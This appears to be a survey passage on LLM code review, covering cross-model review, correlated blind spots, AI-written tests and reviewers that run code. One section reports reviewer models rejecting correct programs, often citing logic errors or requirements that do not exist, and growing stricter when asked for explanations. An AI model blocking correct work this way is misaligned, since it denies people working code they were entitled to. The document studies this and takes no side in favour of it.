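A reviewer that also edits the code can make it worse as well as better. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard contest problems, then reviewed both sets of solutions. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run any code, and it had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version. Like Caridad's study, this one compares review by the same model with review by another developer's model.

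| Writer | Reviewer | Failed drafts repaired | Working drafts broken | Final share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | – | – | 91.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | None | – | – | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failed drafts, whereas a model blind to its own mistakes should have repaired few. Opus repaired 26 of them, but it was also the better programmer, so its lead could reflect skill rather than an advantage in reviewing another model's code. The two reviewers did equally well on Claude's ten failures, although ten is too few to show anything but a very large difference.

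Both reviewers repaired a much larger share of GPT-5.5's failures than of Claude's, which suggests that GPT-5.5 left easier mistakes behind. Claude took 86 seconds on average to write a solution, against 38 for GPT-5.5, and the researchers suggest that Claude may already have caught most of what a second reading could find. At least one of GPT-5.5's failures was a formatting problem rather than a programming mistake. Claude repaired it by removing marks around the program that had stopped the tests from reading it.

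The clearest result is that GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's working solutions and repaired three faulty ones, so fewer programs worked after review than before. In one case, Claude's draft correctly found the median of a moving window of numbers by keeping them in a sorted list. GPT-5.5 replaced the list with another data structure and implemented it incorrectly. Claude also broke one of its own working solutions by changing how the program counted optional digits.

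In the examples the researchers read, helpful reviews tended to repair one detail and keep the rest, while harmful ones discarded a sound design. They did not count how often this happened. The prompt included no instruction to decide first whether the draft needed any change, which may have encouraged rewriting. The researchers suggest testing this explanation.

Models also reject correct code when asked only for a verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* found that asking for more explanation can make this worse. The table shows how often GPT-4o, now an old model, rejected correct programs on two sets of short Python tasks.

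| What the reviewer had to give | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| A yes or no | 26.2% | 35.9% |
| A verdict and an explanation | 58.5% | 74.1% |
| A verdict, an explanation and a fix | 73.2% | 87.9% |

Over the same steps, the share of buggy programs that GPT-4o accepted fell from a few percent to almost none. Asking for more made the model stricter but no better at telling correct programs from buggy ones. On MBPP, asking for an explanation and a fix along with the verdict prevented nearly all of the 19 wrong acceptances but added 267 rejections of correct programs. Asking for only an explanation with the verdict did not make every model stricter. Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed, and a small Mistral model rejected less correct code on all three of the study's benchmarks. Both rejected more once they also had to supply a fix.

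Across all five models, 48% of the explanations for rejecting correct code cited logic errors that did not exist, 14% cited requirements that the task did not contain, and 13% objected to boundary conditions that were correct. The reviewers had not written the reference solutions, so models clearly can over-correct even when the code is neither their own nor another model's. Some of the rejections may be defensible, however. Dong found that MBPP's short descriptions often leave the expected behaviour open, and a reviewer can then reasonably disagree with the tests.

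Reviewers from other developers can also raise false alarms because of gaps in their knowledge. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed work by Claude Opus 4.6 and raised 1,995 false alarms. A keyword search attributed 187 of these to such gaps, and 136 of those were claims that a feature or tool in Claude's work didn't exist. Nobody checked this classification by hand. Still, the pattern resembles the problem with new library functions, where a reviewer with older information rejects a valid call. A reviewer from the same model family as the writer may be less likely to make this mistake if both were trained on information about the same tools.

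### How much a second reviewer finds

Two equally good reviewers can still be useful together if they miss different things. Song tested this with ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all produced in Korean by Claude Opus 4.6. Each of the 30 pieces contained five planted errors, 150 in all.

In the first round, a new session of Claude matched 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 matched 64. If their successes were independent, we would expect both to match about 24 of the same errors (56 × 64 / 150) and both to miss about 54. In fact, both matched 35 and both missed 65, so their misses were correlated even though the two models came from different developers.

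One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors, while two separate reviews by Claude found 64. This comparison is fairer than one review against two, because a second review by the same model also finds new errors. But much of the gain may be due to GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer. On the 145 errors where a full comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

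The mixed pair's 85 is also the best result from any combination of rounds Song tried. Claude matched 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three rounds, and other mixed pairs found as few as 67.

On the ten programs, Claude's review of its own work had a higher F1 score (40.7%) than GPT-5.4's review (37.2%). Claude led because its precision was higher (47% against 36%), though GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors (40% against 37%). On the tutorials, all the outside reviewers scored higher than Claude. These differences are weak evidence at most, because there were only ten items of each type and the results have no error bars.

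Errors of omission were among the hardest to catch. Across all 30 items, Claude found 48% of the planted factual errors, but only 19% of the missing functions and 13% of the places where the work ignored the conditions it would be used in. GPT-5.4, which also saw the original request in this comparison, found 58%, 21% and 26%, respectively.

Song's paper is unusually frank about problems with its own data:

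- Song excluded one full round of same-session reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files.
- The remaining same-model records have no raw model output behind them, so nobody can check them.
- Two-thirds of Claude's reviews in the first round were in English, while the answer key was in Korean. The matching program compared keywords and may have given Claude too little credit.
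- A finding could count as a match because it named the right line, even if it described a different problem.
- GPT-5.4 ran as an agent that could read files in its working folder, and no record shows which folder that was.

According to the paper's logs, Claude wrote the errors as deliberate mistakes. Like most experiments with planted errors, this one is therefore a poor test of shared misconceptions.

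Stone (2026) studied real defects in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*. Over two months, a software team had two to four models review each change independently, then recorded which findings were right. The study covers 18 changes with 154 confirmed problems, and eight model versions from five developers. Seven versions found between 47% and 64% of the problems in the changes they reviewed, and Gemini 3.1 found 15%. Of the 154 problems, 87 (56%) were found by only one model.

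Those numbers suggest that reviewers complement each other, but the list of problems consists almost entirely of what the models found. Defects that both models missed in a change are not on it, so the study can't measure how often two models fail together. It also can't compare a second review by a model from another developer with a second review by the same model, because the team never repeated a review. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a single run in which Codex and Opus each found problems that the other had missed. Its author likewise warns against reading this as an effect of model family, since running the same task again also changes the findings.

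Stone reports that average coverage rises from 33.6% with one developer's models to 57.1% with two, but this overstates the gain because part of it comes from reviewing more of the changes. The calculation counts a problem as missed even if the developer's models never reviewed the change that contained it. For example, Kimi K2.6 found 47 of the 100 problems in the changes it reviewed, but its coverage is calculated as 47 out of 154, or 30.5%.

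In Stone's study, Claude Opus wrote some of the code, and other sessions of Opus reviewed it. These reviews missed defects that outside models caught, but they also found six that no other model did, including some of the most serious in the study. That makes a strong blind spot for a model's own work unlikely, though six cases can't rule out a weak one. A Claude model also helped draft the list of confirmed problems, which could favour the Claude reviewers.

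### Why the results differ

Reviewer strength is the most obvious reason that review by another developer's model helps in some cases and hurts in others. Opus 4.7 helped when it reviewed GPT-5.5's contest solutions, but GPT-5.5 hurt when it reviewed Opus 4.7's. In Song's experiment, two models from other companies reviewed Claude's work. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 32.3% and the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had 24.0%, compared with 28.6% when Claude reviewed its own work.

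A model that is a weak reviewer in general can also look blind to its own mistakes. Dong had Claude Haiku 4.5 write steps of scientific programs, then asked both Haiku and GPT-5.6 Terra to find the faulty ones. With the task description focused on the step under review, a single reading by GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 62% of faulty steps and 20% of correct ones. Haiku, over eight readings, flagged 26% of faulty steps and 18% of correct ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. The gap may only reflect that Haiku is a small, older model, since nobody tested whether it does any better on faulty steps by another writer.

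The source of the defects also matters. Song's defects were planted, while Caridad's bugs, Stone's problems and the failed contest solutions were mistakes that models or people made while trying to write working code. Kumar and colleagues found that models did far worse on real pull requests than on artificial test cases, so they call artificial benchmarks misleading.

The tasks also give reviewers different amounts of information. A contest problem states everything the program must do, but a pull request often doesn't, and even a benchmark can leave gaps. The first three groups of reviewers missed 57 of Dong's 110 faulty functions in every reading. Two models examined those 57 and judged that in 44 cases the description didn't specify the correct output. One of the two was the agent that had run the experiments, so the judgment isn't independent. If they are right, most of those misses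 weren't due to similarity between writer and reviewer, because an unrelated reviewer would lack the same information.

Finally, the studies measure different things. Caridad counts reported bugs and ignores false alarms, which favours a reviewer that comments freely. The contest study counts correct programs at the end, so a reviewer that changes too much scores worse. GPT-5.5 could do well on the first measure and badly on the second even if it detects the same things in both.

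To allow for these differences, an experiment needs the same models in both roles and all three degrees of similarity. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, come closest, though with mathematics, logic and knowledge questions instead of code. They tested 37 open models, each checking its own answers, answers from its own family and answers from other families. Their measure is the gain from keeping only the answers that the checking model accepts:

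gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. For the stronger families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the gain was largest when the model and the checker came from different families, smaller when they were different models from the same family, and close to zero when a model checked itself.

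Part of the reason may be that these models had already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, against 1–2% for the two older families. Lu and colleagues also found that a checker accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions resembled the writer's, even if the two models came from different families. The company that made a reviewer is therefore only a rough guide to how much it differs from the writer. Model strength may explain some of this result, because two strong models may write similar solutions and also make subtler mistakes.

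Even a reviewer trained in a completely different way would miss many of the same bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on a set of bugs, half of which human reviewers had caught before the code was merged and half of which people discovered later. The model's top five findings covered 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught but only 64.2% of those they had missed, so bugs that are hard for people are evidently harder for the model too. Together, people and Opus would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 86% if their successes were independent.

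After allowing for all this, there is some evidence that a model reviews its own code slightly worse than an equally capable outsider would. The best estimate, an average of 2.6 percentage points, comes from Caridad's crossover and could still be due to chance. Lu and colleagues' work makes a real effect more plausible but gives no estimate of its size for code. No experiment has measured the same-family penalty for code with reviewers of equal strength.

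## What tests and specifications add to a second model's review

Reviewers in the earlier experiments often missed a defect because they lacked information, such as how a function should treat an unusual input. A second model that reads the same diff usually lacks that information too. An external check (a test, registry lookup, solver or document) supplies information from outside the reviewer's training. Such checks are readily available for package names and library functions, but for a logic error, someone first has to state what the program should do.

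### Review without a statement of intent

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) argues that AI review is circular without a statement of what the program should do, because the reviewer can only check the code against itself. A model from another developer may make different mistakes, but it has no information about the program's purpose either. Zietsman proposes an executable specification, a list of examples that a machine can run against the code. Each example gives a starting situation, an action and the required result. For instance, if there are ten items and five to a page, opening the second page must show items 6 to 10. AI reviewers would then concentrate on structural problems in the code, such as a half-finished redesign.

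Zietsman ran three small experiments, each with five Python functions that contained one planted bug apiece. Reviewers read each function five times without a specification. In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes such as off-by-one errors, and Claude found all of them every time. In the second, each function broke a convention of some profession. Claude caught three of those bugs every time, one in four readings out of five, and one never. The third experiment used four reviewers and more obscure conventions:

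| Subject of the broken rule | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Start of the gas-trading day | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Electricity bills | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

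The fuel program swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude described the swapped values as the official ones in all five readings, while Gemini caught the swap every time, so a different model helped here without a specification. No model caught the broken diagnosis rule. Zietsman concludes that the rule was absent from their training data, but nobody asked the models to state it, so they may have been able to state the rule and still failed to apply it.

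The specifications caught all 15 bugs, but Zietsman had written each one to target a bug already planted, so this result was inevitable. The reviewers' results also count against the strong form of the argument. In the third experiment, the models found the bug in 57 of 100 readings with no statement of intent, so they must have compared the code with general knowledge as well as with itself. The argument is strongest for rules that exist only in a company's internal documents, and Zietsman acknowledges that no public experiment can test that case.

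An accident in the second experiment suggests that a specification can help even if it isn't executable. The functions' written descriptions originally stated the conventions, and Zietsman had to remove the conventions from them because the reviewer was comparing the code with the descriptions.

### How much a correlated second reviewer adds

Zietsman also claims that when two reviewers' errors are correlated, the share of defects both miss approaches the share that either one misses alone. Suppose each reviewer misses a share m of defects and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is then

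m² + ρ × m(1 − m).

If two reviewers each miss 30% of defects and their misses are independent, both miss 9% of defects. That figure rises to about 15% if their misses have a correlation of 0.3, about 20% at 0.5, and about 28% at 0.9. A second review therefore adds almost nothing only when the correlation is close to 1. When both reviewers have the same miss rate and the correlation is ρ, the second catches 1 − ρ times as many additional defects as an independent reviewer would.

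Measured correlations can be much lower than that. In Song's experiment with planted errors, the correlation between Claude's misses and GPT-5.4's was about 0.3. Adding Claude's review to GPT-5.4's lowered the miss rate by 14 percentage points. An equally good reviewer whose misses were independent of GPT-5.4's would have lowered it by 21.

Combining agents also gives a partial gain on real security flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested agents on 265 changes that had each introduced a vulnerability. Grok 4.6 found 78% of the flaws, GLM 5.3 found 75%, Claude Opus 5.5 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 5 found 59%. Together, all the agents tested found 91% and missed 23 flaws. If these four agents had failed independently, the four alone would have missed only about two.

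The combined figure assumes that someone recognises the right finding among all the others, and much of the gain can be lost at that step. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a coordinating agent merged several reviews into one ranked list. The top five findings from a single review by GPT-5.6 Sol covered 57% of the known bugs. Coverage rose to 61% when three of its reviews were merged and to 60% when reviews by three different models were merged, but both options cost more than three times as much as the single review. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive review raised coverage from 57% to 63% at no extra cost.

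### The case for several AI reviewers

*The End of Code Review* argues that independent agents can take over most review from people, which is nearly the opposite of Zietsman's position. It says people approve generated code because it looks right and passes its tests, while an agent can read the full files, the test suite and the project's history, then write a fix and run it. To reduce misses, it recommends using several agents, possibly with different models and prompts, and requiring them all to agree before a change goes in. Agents should also be able to answer that they don't know. The paper draws on existing studies and reports no new experiment.

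Requiring every reviewer to approve a change reduces misses but adds false alarms. If three reviewers each independently object to 10% of correct changes, together they block 27% of them.

The paper proposes using specialist security reviewers to address correlated blind spots. They may catch more defects, but even a more skilled reviewer can share some of the writer's mistakes. The proposal also doesn't address logic errors, where the reviewer often lacks information about what the user wanted.

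The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. *The End of Code Review* expects developers to spend more time writing precise requirements, and it keeps human oversight for changes that depend on requirements no agent has received. Zietsman would probably put many more changes in that group.

### When code and test share a mistake

Agents often write tests for their own code. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that if an agent misreads the request, its code and its tests can agree with each other and both be wrong. The online shop's order download, which covers 31 days instead of 30, can illustrate this:

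```python
def in_range(day, today, days=30):
    return today - timedelta(days=days) <= day <= today

def test_last_30_days():
    today = date(2026, 12, 5)
    assert in_range(date(2026, 11, 5), today)        # passes
    assert not in_range(date(2026, 11, 4), today)    # passes
```

This looks like a careful test. It checks both sides of the boundary and runs every line of the function. But 5 November to 5 December is 31 days, so the first day should be 6 November. The test's writer found the boundary by the same subtraction as the code. A test that counts the days exposes the error:

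```python
def test_number_of_days():
    today = date(2026, 12, 5)
    included = [n for n in range(60)
                if in_range(today - timedelta(days=n), today)]
    assert len(included) == 30                       # fails: 31
```

The test writer may put the wrong boundary into the first test by copying it from the code, or by reading only the request and making the same mistake again. Having a separate agent write the tests without seeing the code prevents copying. It may not prevent the repeated mistake, especially if the same model writes both the code and the tests.

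An agent can also understand a request but test too little of it. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Django, a Python web framework, that was meant to reject any value other than true or false. The agent checked whether the value was in `(True, False)` and added its own test. Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the code still accepted 1, and the project's official test failed.

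### Do AI-written tests catch AI-written bugs?

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) report the most direct experiment in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten solutions to each task in three sets of Python problems. They kept programs that ran but gave wrong answers, excluding any that failed more than half of the reference tests, and chose the hardest remaining one for each task. The models then wrote tests for these faulty programs. A bug counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

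Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the bugs. Tests the model wrote in the same conversation, after the faulty code, detected about 14%. In a new conversation, showing the code alongside the description lowered detection by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. When a model could see the code, also giving it the description made almost no difference to detection.

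Neither more reasoning nor more tests solved the problem. Claude Haiku wrote 7,789 tests when it had to check its own work and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set detected more bugs. Both sets ran about 97% of the lines of code, so line coverage, a common measure of test quality, did not reflect the difference. Tests often exercised the faulty behaviour but expected the wrong answer.

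Buggy code can mislead models even when people wrote the bug. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) tested 11 models of the 2025 generation on 318 faulty functions from real Java projects. One function was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they contained the same characters, but it also required them to be stored as the same type of object. A model that read the code wrote a test requiring the wrong result.

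Zhao and colleagues compared several kinds of input. The table shows in how many functions the tests exposed the bug, on average across the models:

| What the model saw | Functions with the bug exposed |
|---|---|
| The faulty code | 45 of 318 |
| Neither the code nor a description of it | 55 of 318 |
| A model's description of the intended behaviour | 73 of 318 |
| That description and the faulty code | 52 of 318 |

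All four inputs included the rest of the class, such as the function's name and related functions. Models exposed more of the bugs when they didn't see the faulty code. A model wrote the description after reading the faulty code and trying to infer its purpose. The description helped much less when the input also included the faulty code.

People wrote these bugs, so similar training can't be the only reason models repeat a program's mistakes when they write its tests. Models from all six developers in the study repeated such mistakes, which makes hiding the code a more promising remedy than switching models.

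Hiding the code from the model that writes the tests has limits too. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, even tests written from the description missed three-quarters of the bugs, although the selection favoured hard ones. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had models write test suites from a specification alone, then ran the suites on a correct program written by people and on incorrect programs written by the same model.

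| Model | Suites that passed the correct human program | Suites that failed the model's own wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 51% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 84% |

A good suite would score high in both columns. Fable 5's suites rarely rejected its own wrong programs but often rejected the correct human one. A model that misreads the specification the same way when writing code and tests would produce this pattern. The evidence is thin because the 13% comes from only seven projects and has a 95% interval of 1% to 29%. GLM-5.2's suites rejected most of its wrong programs, but more than half of the suites also rejected the correct one, so they would raise many false alarms.

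### What reviewers gain by running code

OpenAI found that GPT-5 reviewed better with tools, but GPT-5 gained access to the whole repository at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from running code.

Guo and colleagues gave the same reviewing models different evidence and compared their verdicts. Six models judged 122 attempts, 90 of which were faulty, by GPT-5.4 to fix real software issues. They first saw organised but unchecked notes on the changed code and what might be missing, then the results of the project's official tests. With the test results, GPT-4.1 caught all of the faulty attempts, up from 69%, and rejected none of the correct ones, down from 62%. Five of the six models improved on both measures.

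This is an upper limit, because the same official tests decided which attempts counted as correct, so the reviewers mostly had to read the test results. In ordinary work, someone first has to write a test that shows whether the code is correct.

Guo and colleagues therefore also had a model write tests, and kept only those that failed on the old code because the requested behaviour was missing. Changes that still failed their test were faulty 82% of the time, and those that passed were faulty 70% of the time. About 74% of all the changes were faulty, so the test results added little information, though that rate may differ among changes for which the model produced a usable test. The full system, which sent unresolved cases to a small reviewing model, caught 76% of the faulty changes but also rejected 66% of the correct ones.

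Newer reviewers can write and run their own tests. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 changes to Django that agents had written and that had passed a benchmark's tests. Stricter tests and a further check classed 55 of them as wrong. The reviewers had the issue's text and the whole repository. The table shows how many of the wrong changes they accepted at two settings for how much work the model does:

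| Reviewer | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all settings, the reviewers rejected correct changes in only 27 of 315 reviews (9%), so their objections were fairly reliable, though their approval was not. Every reviewer in the study had tools, so it doesn't measure what running code added.

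Reviewers that can run code may also rarely do so. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, agents spent 75% of their steps reading and searching and 8% running code. Running code did sometimes settle a question. When reviewing a change to a video downloader, Claude Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code and found that the code worked on only two of the nine livestream pages tested.

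A reviewer that can run code may still review some code better than other code. Trębacz and colleagues tested GPT-5.1-Codex on known bugs in OpenAI's own software. It consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in code written by Codex, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster when it had less time to think. A shared blind spot would produce this pattern, but the two sets may have contained different kinds of bug. An earlier AI reviewer had found all the bugs, so the test excluded any that such reviewers never see.

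### What the checks cannot settle

A test can check for behaviour that nobody asked for. In the Django study, 32 of the 55 wrong changes had failed a test of behaviour that the issue may not require. When Shen and colleagues excluded these 32, the results no longer supported the finding that more effort reduces wrong approvals. They had already reclassified seven other changes as correct because the tests required details such as the name of an internal function or the wording of a message.

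When a test fails on a program that works as intended, the fault may be in the test or the specification. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) distinguishes three cases: the test requires something the specification doesn't support, the specification contradicts the program's behaviour, or the specification doesn't cover the point. Correcting the test is enough only in the first case. In the other two, someone has to decide what the program should do.

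Models can misread even a detailed specification. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, many of the agents were given one and still computed the wrong circle. Their programs passed the acceptance tests anyway, because a test covers only the inputs that someone selected or that were generated at random. Tests may also miss failures that depend on timing, such as deadlocks, or that occur when a network fails partway through a task.

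A reviewer can also mistake a statement of intent for evidence that the code fulfils it. In a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, a comment and the pull request's description both stated the intended behaviour, but the code did something else. Every model in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* approved the faulty condition. A test of the intended behaviour could have exposed the difference.

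The specification itself may be wrong. If the shop's customers need their orders for the last calendar month, a program that returns exactly 30 days will pass every test and satisfy every reviewer, and the shop will learn of the mistake only when customers complain.
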